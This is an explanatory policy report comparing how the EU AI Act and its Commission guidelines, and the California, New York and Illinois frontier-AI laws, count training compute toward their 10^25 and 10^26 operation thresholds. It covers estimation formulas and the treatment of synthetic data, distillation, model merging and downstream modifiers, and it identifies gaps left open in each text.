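# How training-compute counting rules differ between the EU and the United States, and whether they can be harmonized

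## What is training compute, and why do laws count it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used it to identify models that carry extra legal duties. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer whose model exceeds a threshold may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety framework, test the model for dangerous capabilities or report serious incidents. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois.

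The American threshold is nominally ten times higher than the European one, but the actual ratio is less certain because the two sides count different things. A large model is developed in many steps over months, and lawmakers have to decide, without a technical standard, which steps count toward the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, reports no agreed way of measuring training compute, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes the same gap.

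### Operations and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows fractions. Most AI training uses this kind of arithmetic. The US state laws also count integer (whole-number) arithmetic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), for instance, covers "integer or floating-point operations". Commentary tends to omit integer operations, as Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* does in its summary of the three state laws.

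A FLOP is a unit of quantity, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's performance to the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips at that speed, and more in practice because chips run well below their rated speed.

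Legal commentary often mixes up the two quantities, partly because their abbreviations look alike. "FLOPS" in capitals usually means operations per second, while many writers use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP. The mistake matters because some legal instruments use both quantities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set one reporting threshold for models, at 10^26 total operations, and another for computing clusters, based on their capacity per second.

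### Where the operations go

A language model is a network of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a *forward pass*, the network computes an output from its input. In a *backward pass*, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error in that output, so that it can adjust them. Nearly all the operations in model development are part of one of these passes.

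Development begins with small experiments, where the operations go into training miniature models that developers use to compare designs and then throw away. Developers then prepare the data, using existing models to write new training text (synthetic data) and to grade or discard text from the web. The operations in this stage are forward passes.

Pre-training is the main run, in which the network learns to predict text across trillions of tokens, with a forward and a backward pass for each one. Fine-tuning repeats the same arithmetic on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task, often many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then favours whatever scored well. Generating the attempts, scoring them and updating the model all take operations.

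Two more techniques use existing models. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a teacher model. This requires operations for the teacher's forward passes and the new model's training, in addition to those already used to train the teacher. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for example by averaging them. Averaging takes almost no compute, so nearly all the operations come from training the original models.

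In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so those percentages are a poor guide to current frontier models. Published figures for a model's "training compute" still typically cover only the final pre-training run. A counting rule with a wider pipeline scope (the set of steps whose operations it includes) will therefore give a larger number for the same model.

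### Two basic estimates

Nobody tallies 10^25 operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of estimating them, and both were in wide use before any law called for them. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates two results at each layer of the network: how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed, which the software uses to adjust them, and how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it uses in the calculation for the preceding layer. Each result takes one multiplication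 and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations, bringing the total to six.

The Commission's worked example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, but other designs need more care.

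By the same reasoning, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it, because the model performs only the forward pass. Suppose a developer has a model write ten samples, keeps the best one, and trains a model of the same size on it. For each token kept, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter and training takes about 6. Whether a law counts the generation, and whether it counts the nine discarded samples, can therefore affect the total more than the training itself does.

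The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves during training. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip in a low-precision number format and a utilisation of 40%, which gives 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 72 days on a cluster of 20,000 chips.

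A developer needs the model's design and token count to use the first formula, while the second requires only usage records. A cloud company that rents out the chips also has some of those records. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined agreement between the two kinds of estimate as one possible check on what a developer declares. The estimates can differ by enough to matter when a model is near a threshold.

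### Why lawmakers use it

Much of the appeal of training compute is that regulators can use it before a model's release, in time to require precautions. Capability tests require at least a partly trained model, and user numbers are available only after a public launch. Developers plan their compute budgets before the main training run starts because the chips are expensive and must be reserved. The AI Act relies on this planning by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends.

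As the European Commission points out, compute also combines model size and the quantity of training data into a single number, so one threshold can replace two, and providers can estimate it fairly easily.

These advantages would matter little if training compute were unrelated to what models can do. Lawmakers rely on *scaling laws* to connect the two. These laws describe how a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with lower error have generally been more capable, and more capable models have generally had more potential for harm, but each step in this reasoning is less reliable than the one before. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator could not have predicted that jump from a smooth curve of prediction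 error. Harm also depends heavily on who uses a model and for what.

Even Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk and argue for using it only as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when discussing a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose. Some critics doubt that compute should be used even as a filter. The AI Act allows exceptions on both sides of its 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

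Another attraction of counting compute is that the cost of training keeps most universities and small firms out of scope without a special exemption. Clark estimated that, at the prices of the time, renting chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $69 million for 10^26, before adding 50% for bugs and failed runs. The same money buys more operations every year, however.

Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model. This holds when the total covers every step that adds capability, but if a rule leaves one out, a developer can move operations into that step, keep the capability and report a smaller number.

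### Threshold, counting rule and duty

Laws that use training compute can differ in three respects. The *threshold* is the amount of compute above which a law applies. The *counting rule* determines which operations count toward that total and how a developer may estimate them. The *duty* is what the developer must do once the law applies.

Laws with the same compute threshold can still differ in the duties they impose and in how they count compute. Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 both use the figure of 10^26 operations, but the order required developers to report to the federal government, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Differences in counting are harder to see. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its training data. If a rule counts both, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model exceeds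 the threshold, but if it counts only pre-training, the same model falls a fifth below it. This report focuses on counting rules and discusses thresholds and duties where the count decides whether they apply.

These laws take effect at different times. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026. The act also takes effect in January 2027, but its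 framework and audit duties start in 2028.

Federal policy is less settled. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on entering office in January 2025. That same month, the Commerce Department issued an export framework with controls on some closed models' weights. BTW Media reports that the department told its officers in May 2025 not to enforce the framework but had yet to rescind it formally. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 and pending in committee. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill that also uses 10^26 operations and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress.

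| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California | SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
| US federal | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Revoked |
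| US federal | FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Proposed |
| US federal | 2025 bill with a role for the Secretary of Energy | 10^26 | Proposed |

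## What does the EU count?

The EU's counting rule comes from three texts of different legal weight. Article 51(2) of the AI Act is binding law. Under it, a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act classes models with these capabilities as models "with systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on their providers, the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market.

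The article does not list the computation that a provider has to add up, but Recital 111 partly does. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which predates the Commission's guidance, concludes from this wording that fine-tuning probably counts.

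Nearly all the detail on what the EU counts comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared on 18 July 2025 with an annex on training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider may count differently, but it would then have to defend its reading of Article 51(2) to the Commission and perhaps in court.

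### Two meanings of "training compute"

The annex gives two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which covers the arithmetic of training itself. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative total described in recital 111. Providers also use the cumulative total to determine whether their model counts as one with systemic risk.

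The European Commission needs the narrower count because the 10^25 threshold isn't its only use for compute. Compute also helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose, where the line is 10^23, and whether a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission doesn't explain why it uses a narrower count in these cases, but this spares smaller developers from tracing how their data was generated.

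Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations for training and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The narrow count is 7 × 10^24 and the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25. The presumption of systemic risk depends on the cumulative count, so it applies here. If generating the data had taken 2 × 10^24 operations, the cumulative count would have been 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply. The model's training compute for other purposes would then be the narrow count, 7 × 10^24.

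The narrow definition does not make clear whether to count the computation that generates a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of experts advising the Commission, also based their proposal on computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. For unclear cases, they added a test that a provider should also count computation that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. Generating attempts meets this test because the model then trains on them, but the Commission did not include the test in the annex. The cumulative count is broad enough to include this computation.

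### What goes into the cumulative total

As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any that directly contributes to parameter updates. It decided against an exhaustive list of what to count because training methods change too quickly. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

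This rule depends on what the computation did, while the recital refers to what the developer intended. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests may not intend to make it more capable, but the fine-tuning counts because it updates parameters. Erben and colleagues argued for counting safety training because safety techniques are hard to separate from techniques that add capability, and can add some themselves.

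The provider counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data, including samples it later discards, if the data is not publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer could not have selected the 10 without generating the rest.

If a developer keeps one in ten generated samples, and the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 for training. Under the annex's wording, it doesn't matter who ran the generating model, so the compute used to generate a private dataset bought from another company also counts.

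Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data because auditors would struggle to find it in a dataset or to guess which model produced it, and because the same data can train any number of models. But they acknowledged that the recital lists synthetic data generation as something to include. The Commission would have found it hard to ignore that wording in its guidelines.

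When a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the EU also counts the compute that produced those weights toward the new model's total. If ten models were each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, each would fall below the threshold, but a model made by merging them would exceed it, with a total of 9 × 10^25.

A model merged from ten others is rarely ten times as capable, which is an objection to adding up their training compute. Erben and colleagues noted that merging brings diminishing returns and that a strict rule could discourage a useful technique. For models built from existing parts, they suggested counting the compute of the largest part by default, but admitted that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For merged models with a common ancestor, they proposed counting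 the ancestor's compute once.

The annex does not cover merged models that share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes two variants with another 10^24 operations each, and averages their weights. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the base counts once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once seems the better reading, since the developer performed those operations only once.

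### What stays out

The European Commission lists six examples of compute that providers need not include, but explains only some of them. It reserves the right to change the list as technology develops.

| Compute that providers may leave out | Commission's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Such data may be indistinguishable from other public data |
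| Evaluations, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and other purely diagnostic work | It does not enhance the model's capabilities |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | It helps only through lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | None |
| Recomputation to save memory | None |

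The exemption for public data is practical because a developer who collects text from the web cannot tell how much of it a model wrote. But the annex does not limit the exemption to data that the developer found. In the example above, publishing the 10 selected samples would apparently take the generation out of the count and reduce the figure for that step from 26 operations per parameter to 6. It would also give the dataset to the developer's competitors.

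The compute used to generate discarded samples appears to count only if other samples from the same batch are used for training. If a developer generates a million samples and trains on a thousand of them, the compute for all million counts. If it decides that the whole batch is poor, throws it away and starts again with better instructions, the batch appears to be a failed experiment and its compute is not counted, even though the operations may be identical.

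The exclusion for distillation covers only the parent model's training. The forward passes the parent runs to produce outputs for the new model to learn from count as synthetic data generation, unless the data is public. For example, a parent with a trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses about 2 × 10^24 operations to generate a trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^23. The new model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold, even though its parent's training compute was twenty times the threshold.

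Erben and colleagues give a reason for such exclusions. They found no reliable way to determine how much of the compute used for an auxiliary model improves the main model's training data. They recommended counting the forward passes of a teacher or preference model but not its training, which is close to the Commission's position. They would have made an exception for two models that train each other, counting the training of both, but the annex does not include one.

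The Commission excludes a parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this would exempt a model's own pre-training if the model was later trained on its own outputs, which contradicts the rule that all parameter updates count. A more sensible reading is that a provider does not have to count the same training twice, once for the model and once for the same model as parent.

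Neither list includes computation that users trigger after release, although a model can often do better on a hard task by using more of it. The recital refers to activities before deployment, which suggests that such computation does not count. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern this computation, lists the AI Act's threshold as "silent" on it.

### When counting starts and stops

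Developers now update models continually, so the total also depends on where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, both before and after release. The provider therefore cannot restart the count by giving a fine-tuned version a new name.

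The EU also counts some compute spent before a model's lifecycle begins. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic data for pre-training and to train any reused weights, even if those weights are years old. Small experimental runs before pre-training do not count because developers use them only to learn.

The guidelines are in some tension with the recital over when counting stops. The recital covers activities before deployment, but the Commission wants providers below the threshold to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", which continues after release. If later training counts, a model released at 8 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold with its third update of 10^24. A provider could object that the recital leaves out training after the first release. The Commission could answer that each updated version is itself deployed, and that the training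 for it happened before that deployment. No court has settled the point.

### When another firm modifies the model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model it did not develop, called a downstream modifier, to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute indicates such a change.

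The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of new text takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed number would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

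A modifier that does not know how much compute went into the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback figure. For an original with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallback is usually stricter than the rule it replaces. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 before the one-third rule makes it a provider, while one that doesn't know reaches the limit at 3.3 × 10^24. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask how much compute the original took. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, advises original providers to consider what their licence agreements should require of modifiers.

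A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold on a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. It may be unclear who modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

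### From the consultation paper to the final text

The guidelines differ considerably from *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper that the Commission's AI Office released for comment in April 2025. The working paper was not a full draft, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls the paper's contents the "Preliminary Approach".

| Subject | Consultation paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
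|---|---|---|
| Indicative compute for a general-purpose model | 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Further training by the original provider | Can create a new model if it exceeds a third of the relevant threshold | Always the same model |
| Modification by another firm | Fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 | A third of the original model's training compute |
| Original and modification together exceed 10^25 | Modifier becomes provider of a model with systemic risk, if it can know the original's total | No equivalent rule |
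| Private synthetic data | Counted | Counted |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Excluded |
| Training of teacher models in distillation | No mention | Excluded |
| Tolerance in estimates | 5% | 30% |

The AI Office had proposed setting the threshold for modifiers at a third of the legal threshold, which is a fixed number. The final rule sets it at a third of the original model's compute. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, this change raised the threshold for modifiers from about 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Orrick incorrectly describes the threshold as unchanged.

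The final text drops the consultation paper's rule on combined totals, which leaves a gap. For example, one firm might train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, all spent on parameter updates, and another might modify it with 2 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the consultation paper, the second firm would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew the original figure or could reasonably have been expected to know it. Under the final text, the indicative rule does not make it a provider at all, because it added less than a third of the original compute. If the original developer had done the same extra training, the model would have crossed the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model individually.

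Under the European Commission's final annex, a teacher model's training compute counts towards a new model's total if the teacher's weights end up in the new model, as in merging or initialisation. It does not count if the new model only learned from the teacher's outputs, as in distillation. Summaries of the annex and the AI Office's earlier consultation paper conflict on whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's compute. The consultation paper did not mention distillation. It did ask providers to include the training of "original models" when they combined those models or reused their parameters, and a reader could easily take this to cover teachers, even though distillation passes on a model's outputs rather than its weights.

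Some developers cut a small model out of a large one and then train it on the large one's outputs. The rule on reused weights would include the large model's training compute in the total, but the exclusion for distillation would leave it out. The annex does not establish which rule takes priority, and the answer could determine whether the presumption applies to a small model derived from a frontier one.

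The reason for excluding research also changed. The AI Office had wanted to leave out activities before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping and smaller test runs. The Commission instead based the exemption on how the compute helps rather than when it is used, so an experiment conducted alongside the main run is exempt on the same terms as an earlier one. The AI Office had also expressly excluded methods that improve a model while it is in use, such as scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps), but the final annex omits that sentence.

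### Changes since July 2025

The guidelines do not appear to have changed since publication. The European Commission's page for the official text dates them 18 July 2025 and offers no amended version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from 30 July 2026, dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion and open-source exemptions as the 2025 text. The July date is probably the original one with the wrong year, and neither date is good evidence of a new version.

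A regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026. Mayer Brown's summary of its main effects includes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create fake nude images, but mentions no change to Article 51. *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force in September 2026. The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions about general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says these cover how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk.

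The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The lists of included and excluded compute are simpler to change because they are in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw itself. It has set no date for a review.

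## What do California, New York and Illinois count?

California, New York and Illinois each set out their counting rule in two sentences of statute, with no equivalent of the European Commission's annex. The sentences are the same in all three laws apart from cross-references. The first defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a figure the states took from Executive Order 14110. The second lists some of the training that goes into the total.

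A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialised model, such as one trained only on protein sequences, would probably fall outside all three laws, however much compute its training used.

### California's rule on later training

California's enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the total to include computing for "the original training run". It must also include computing for changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which the law lists as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

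Under this wording, compute from all stages of training is added together. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and spends another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone. If a developer fine-tunes version 1 into version 2, and version 2 into version 3, the total for version 3 includes the compute from the original training run and both rounds of fine-tuning. Training after release also counts, because "any subsequent" training has no end date. The EU's texts are less clear on that point.

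Computing "for" reinforcement learning seems to include generating the model's attempts and scoring them, as well as updating the weights, since training requires all three. Attempts that score badly would count for the same reason.

The word "material" is harder to interpret, and SB 53 doesn't define it. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that the drafters considered all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to be material, in which case even a small amount of fine-tuning counts. A developer could argue that only material fine-tuning counts. The dispute would rarely matter, because minor fine-tuning takes few operations, but it could determine whether a model just below the threshold crosses it.

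SB 53 uses a different test, whether a model is "substantially modified", to determine when a developer must publish a new transparency report. A modification can therefore add to the compute total without requiring a new report. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they apply it. Crowell points out that Illinois doesn't define the term either.

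### What the rule leaves open

Lawyers ordinarily read "include" as introducing examples, so the list of training stages may not be complete. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, while the New York and Illinois laws have no such clause. However, the basic definition concerns the operations with which a model "was trained", and a court may hesitate to penalise a developer for not counting something the statute doesn't mention.

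Synthetic data is the largest omission. If the developer in the example above had spent the 3 × 10^25 operations on generating training text instead of on reinforcement learning, it would be unclear whether the model was a frontier model. "Computing for the original training run" could cover preparing data specially for that run, but it less clearly covers a dataset that the developer generated years earlier and has used in several models. The narrower reading, which leaves data generation out, seems somewhat more likely, because California's legislators could have borrowed wording from the AI Act's Recital 111, which already mentioned synthetic data when they wrote SB 53.

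SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A distilled model has its own weights, so its teacher is hardly a "preceding foundation model" that the developer modified, and the teacher's training probably doesn't count. The operations that the teacher uses to write the training examples raise the same question as any other synthetic data. If the developer instead cuts a small model out of a large one and then trains it further, that looks like modifying a preceding model, so the large model's training would count. The EU's annex contains conflicting rules for this case.

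SB 53 is written as if every model descends from a single original training run, so it is unclear how to count compute for a merged model. If a developer averages the weights of three models that it trained separately, the law doesn't specify whether to add up all three training runs or count only one.

Whether discarded runs count depends largely on what "the original training run" means. A run that the developer abandons without keeping any of the weights is probably not part of it. Interrupted runs are more difficult. Suppose hardware failures repeatedly force a developer to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The finished model retains the results of 9.7 × 10^25 operations, but the developer performed another 5 × 10^24 for the same run whose results were lost. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 if the lost work counts and 9.7 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

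SB 53 doesn't prescribe an estimation method or allow a margin of error. A developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^25, plus or minus 10%, has no official instruction on whether to treat the model as covered. SB 53 also doesn't mention recomputation, which the EU excludes but a literal count of the operations a chip performs would include. Read as broadly as possible, "integer operations" would also include the arithmetic chips use to track where they store data. Legislators almost certainly didn't mean to count that arithmetic, but SB 53 doesn't exclude it.

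### When another firm does the later training

California's duties apply to a "frontier developer", so a modified model's status matters only if some firm qualifies as its frontier developer. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated firm then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the second firm is the developer making the modification, the first firm's model is the preceding model, and the two amounts total 1.1 × 10^26.

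Whether either firm is a frontier developer is much less clear. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The first firm has used only 9 × 10^25 operations and the second only 2 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, neither firm is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for the model even though it is a frontier model.

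A regulator could reply that the definition refers back to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include the original training run, so a firm that builds on existing weights "uses" the operations that produced them. This reading would close the gap, but it would also treat a firm that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open model as a frontier developer. That result is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

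Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's identical definition as excluding companies that only host other firms' models or build applications on them. That reading is uncontroversial, since those companies don't train anything. It is less clear whether the definition covers a firm that continues training another firm's model.

California's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with part of this problem. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

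### How New York came to use the same words

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a different test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article and moved the start date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to 1 January 2027.

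Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's 2025 text, since amended, covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. The 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which summarizes that text, adds that the distilled model's own compute had to cost more than $5 million.

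The amendment kept only the 10^26 figure. It removed the cost test and the distillation clause from the definition of a frontier model. It also removed a second cost test, which determined who counted as a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test replaced it.

At the rental prices Clark used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold by roughly 40%, and by more as computing became cheaper. But $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at the same prices, so the 2025 text's distillation clause could have covered a distilled model with less than a tenth of the compute the amended law requires.

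The amendment also added California's sentence on later training to New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had listed fine-tuning as part of the count for California but not for New York. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines "foundation model", "frontier model" and "frontier developer" in the same words as California's law, apart from cross-references and a linking "and".

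The state laws could still come to mean different things. New York repealed a clause covering distilled models, so a developer there can argue that the legislature considered covering them, decided against it, and meant them to be judged on their own training alone. California's legislators never removed such a clause from SB 53. The New York argument is strong for excluding the compute used to train the teacher model, but weaker for excluding the compute the teacher uses to generate examples, which the repealed clause didn't address.

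### Where Illinois departs

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the two counting sentences, but uses "described in this definition" where the other laws refer to a numbered paragraph. Its other definitions that affect coverage differ from theirs in several ways.

| Term | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: the act of training | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | "trains, or initiates the training of" |
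| Frontier developer: the compute | "at least as much" as the specifications require, which "the person has used, or intends to use" | "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" |
| Artificial intelligence model | Same definition in both states | No definition; the act borrows a definition of "artificial intelligence" from another Illinois law and adds generative AI |
| Person | New York has a list of entities; SB 53 has no definition | New York's list, with "business, trust" in place of "business trust" |
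| Deploy | Excludes giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Also excludes access mainly for "researching" it |

The changes to the definition of "frontier developer" matter most. Illinois dropped the words "the person has used", which are the main obstacle to counting another firm's operations toward a modifier's total. Its text refers only to training a frontier model with computing power that meets the specifications, which include the original training run. A firm that continues training someone else's model is therefore somewhat more likely to be covered in Illinois, although "trains" still points to the firm's own work.

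Illinois also dropped "intends to use". In California and New York, a developer that plans to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of training. The Illinois wording about initiating training probably has the same effect, but Illinois defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that no such model exists until the total passes that figure. A firm that finished its training before 2027 could also argue that the present tense of "trains" puts it outside the act, but this argument looks weak because courts seldom attach much weight to tense in a statute.

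In both New York and Illinois, a "person" can be a group "acting in concert". Two firms that agree to divide the training of one model, with 7 × 10^25 operations from one and 5 × 10^25 from the other, could therefore count as a single frontier developer. This partly closes the gap for models that pass from firm to firm, but it doesn't cover a stranger who downloads published weights.

### Who can settle the open questions

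Of the three states, only New York gives an agency general power to make rules under its frontier AI law. The RAISE Act authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the act. The office could not change the 10^26 figure, but it could probably define "computing for the original training run", exclude recomputation or approve a formula. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend legislative amendments.

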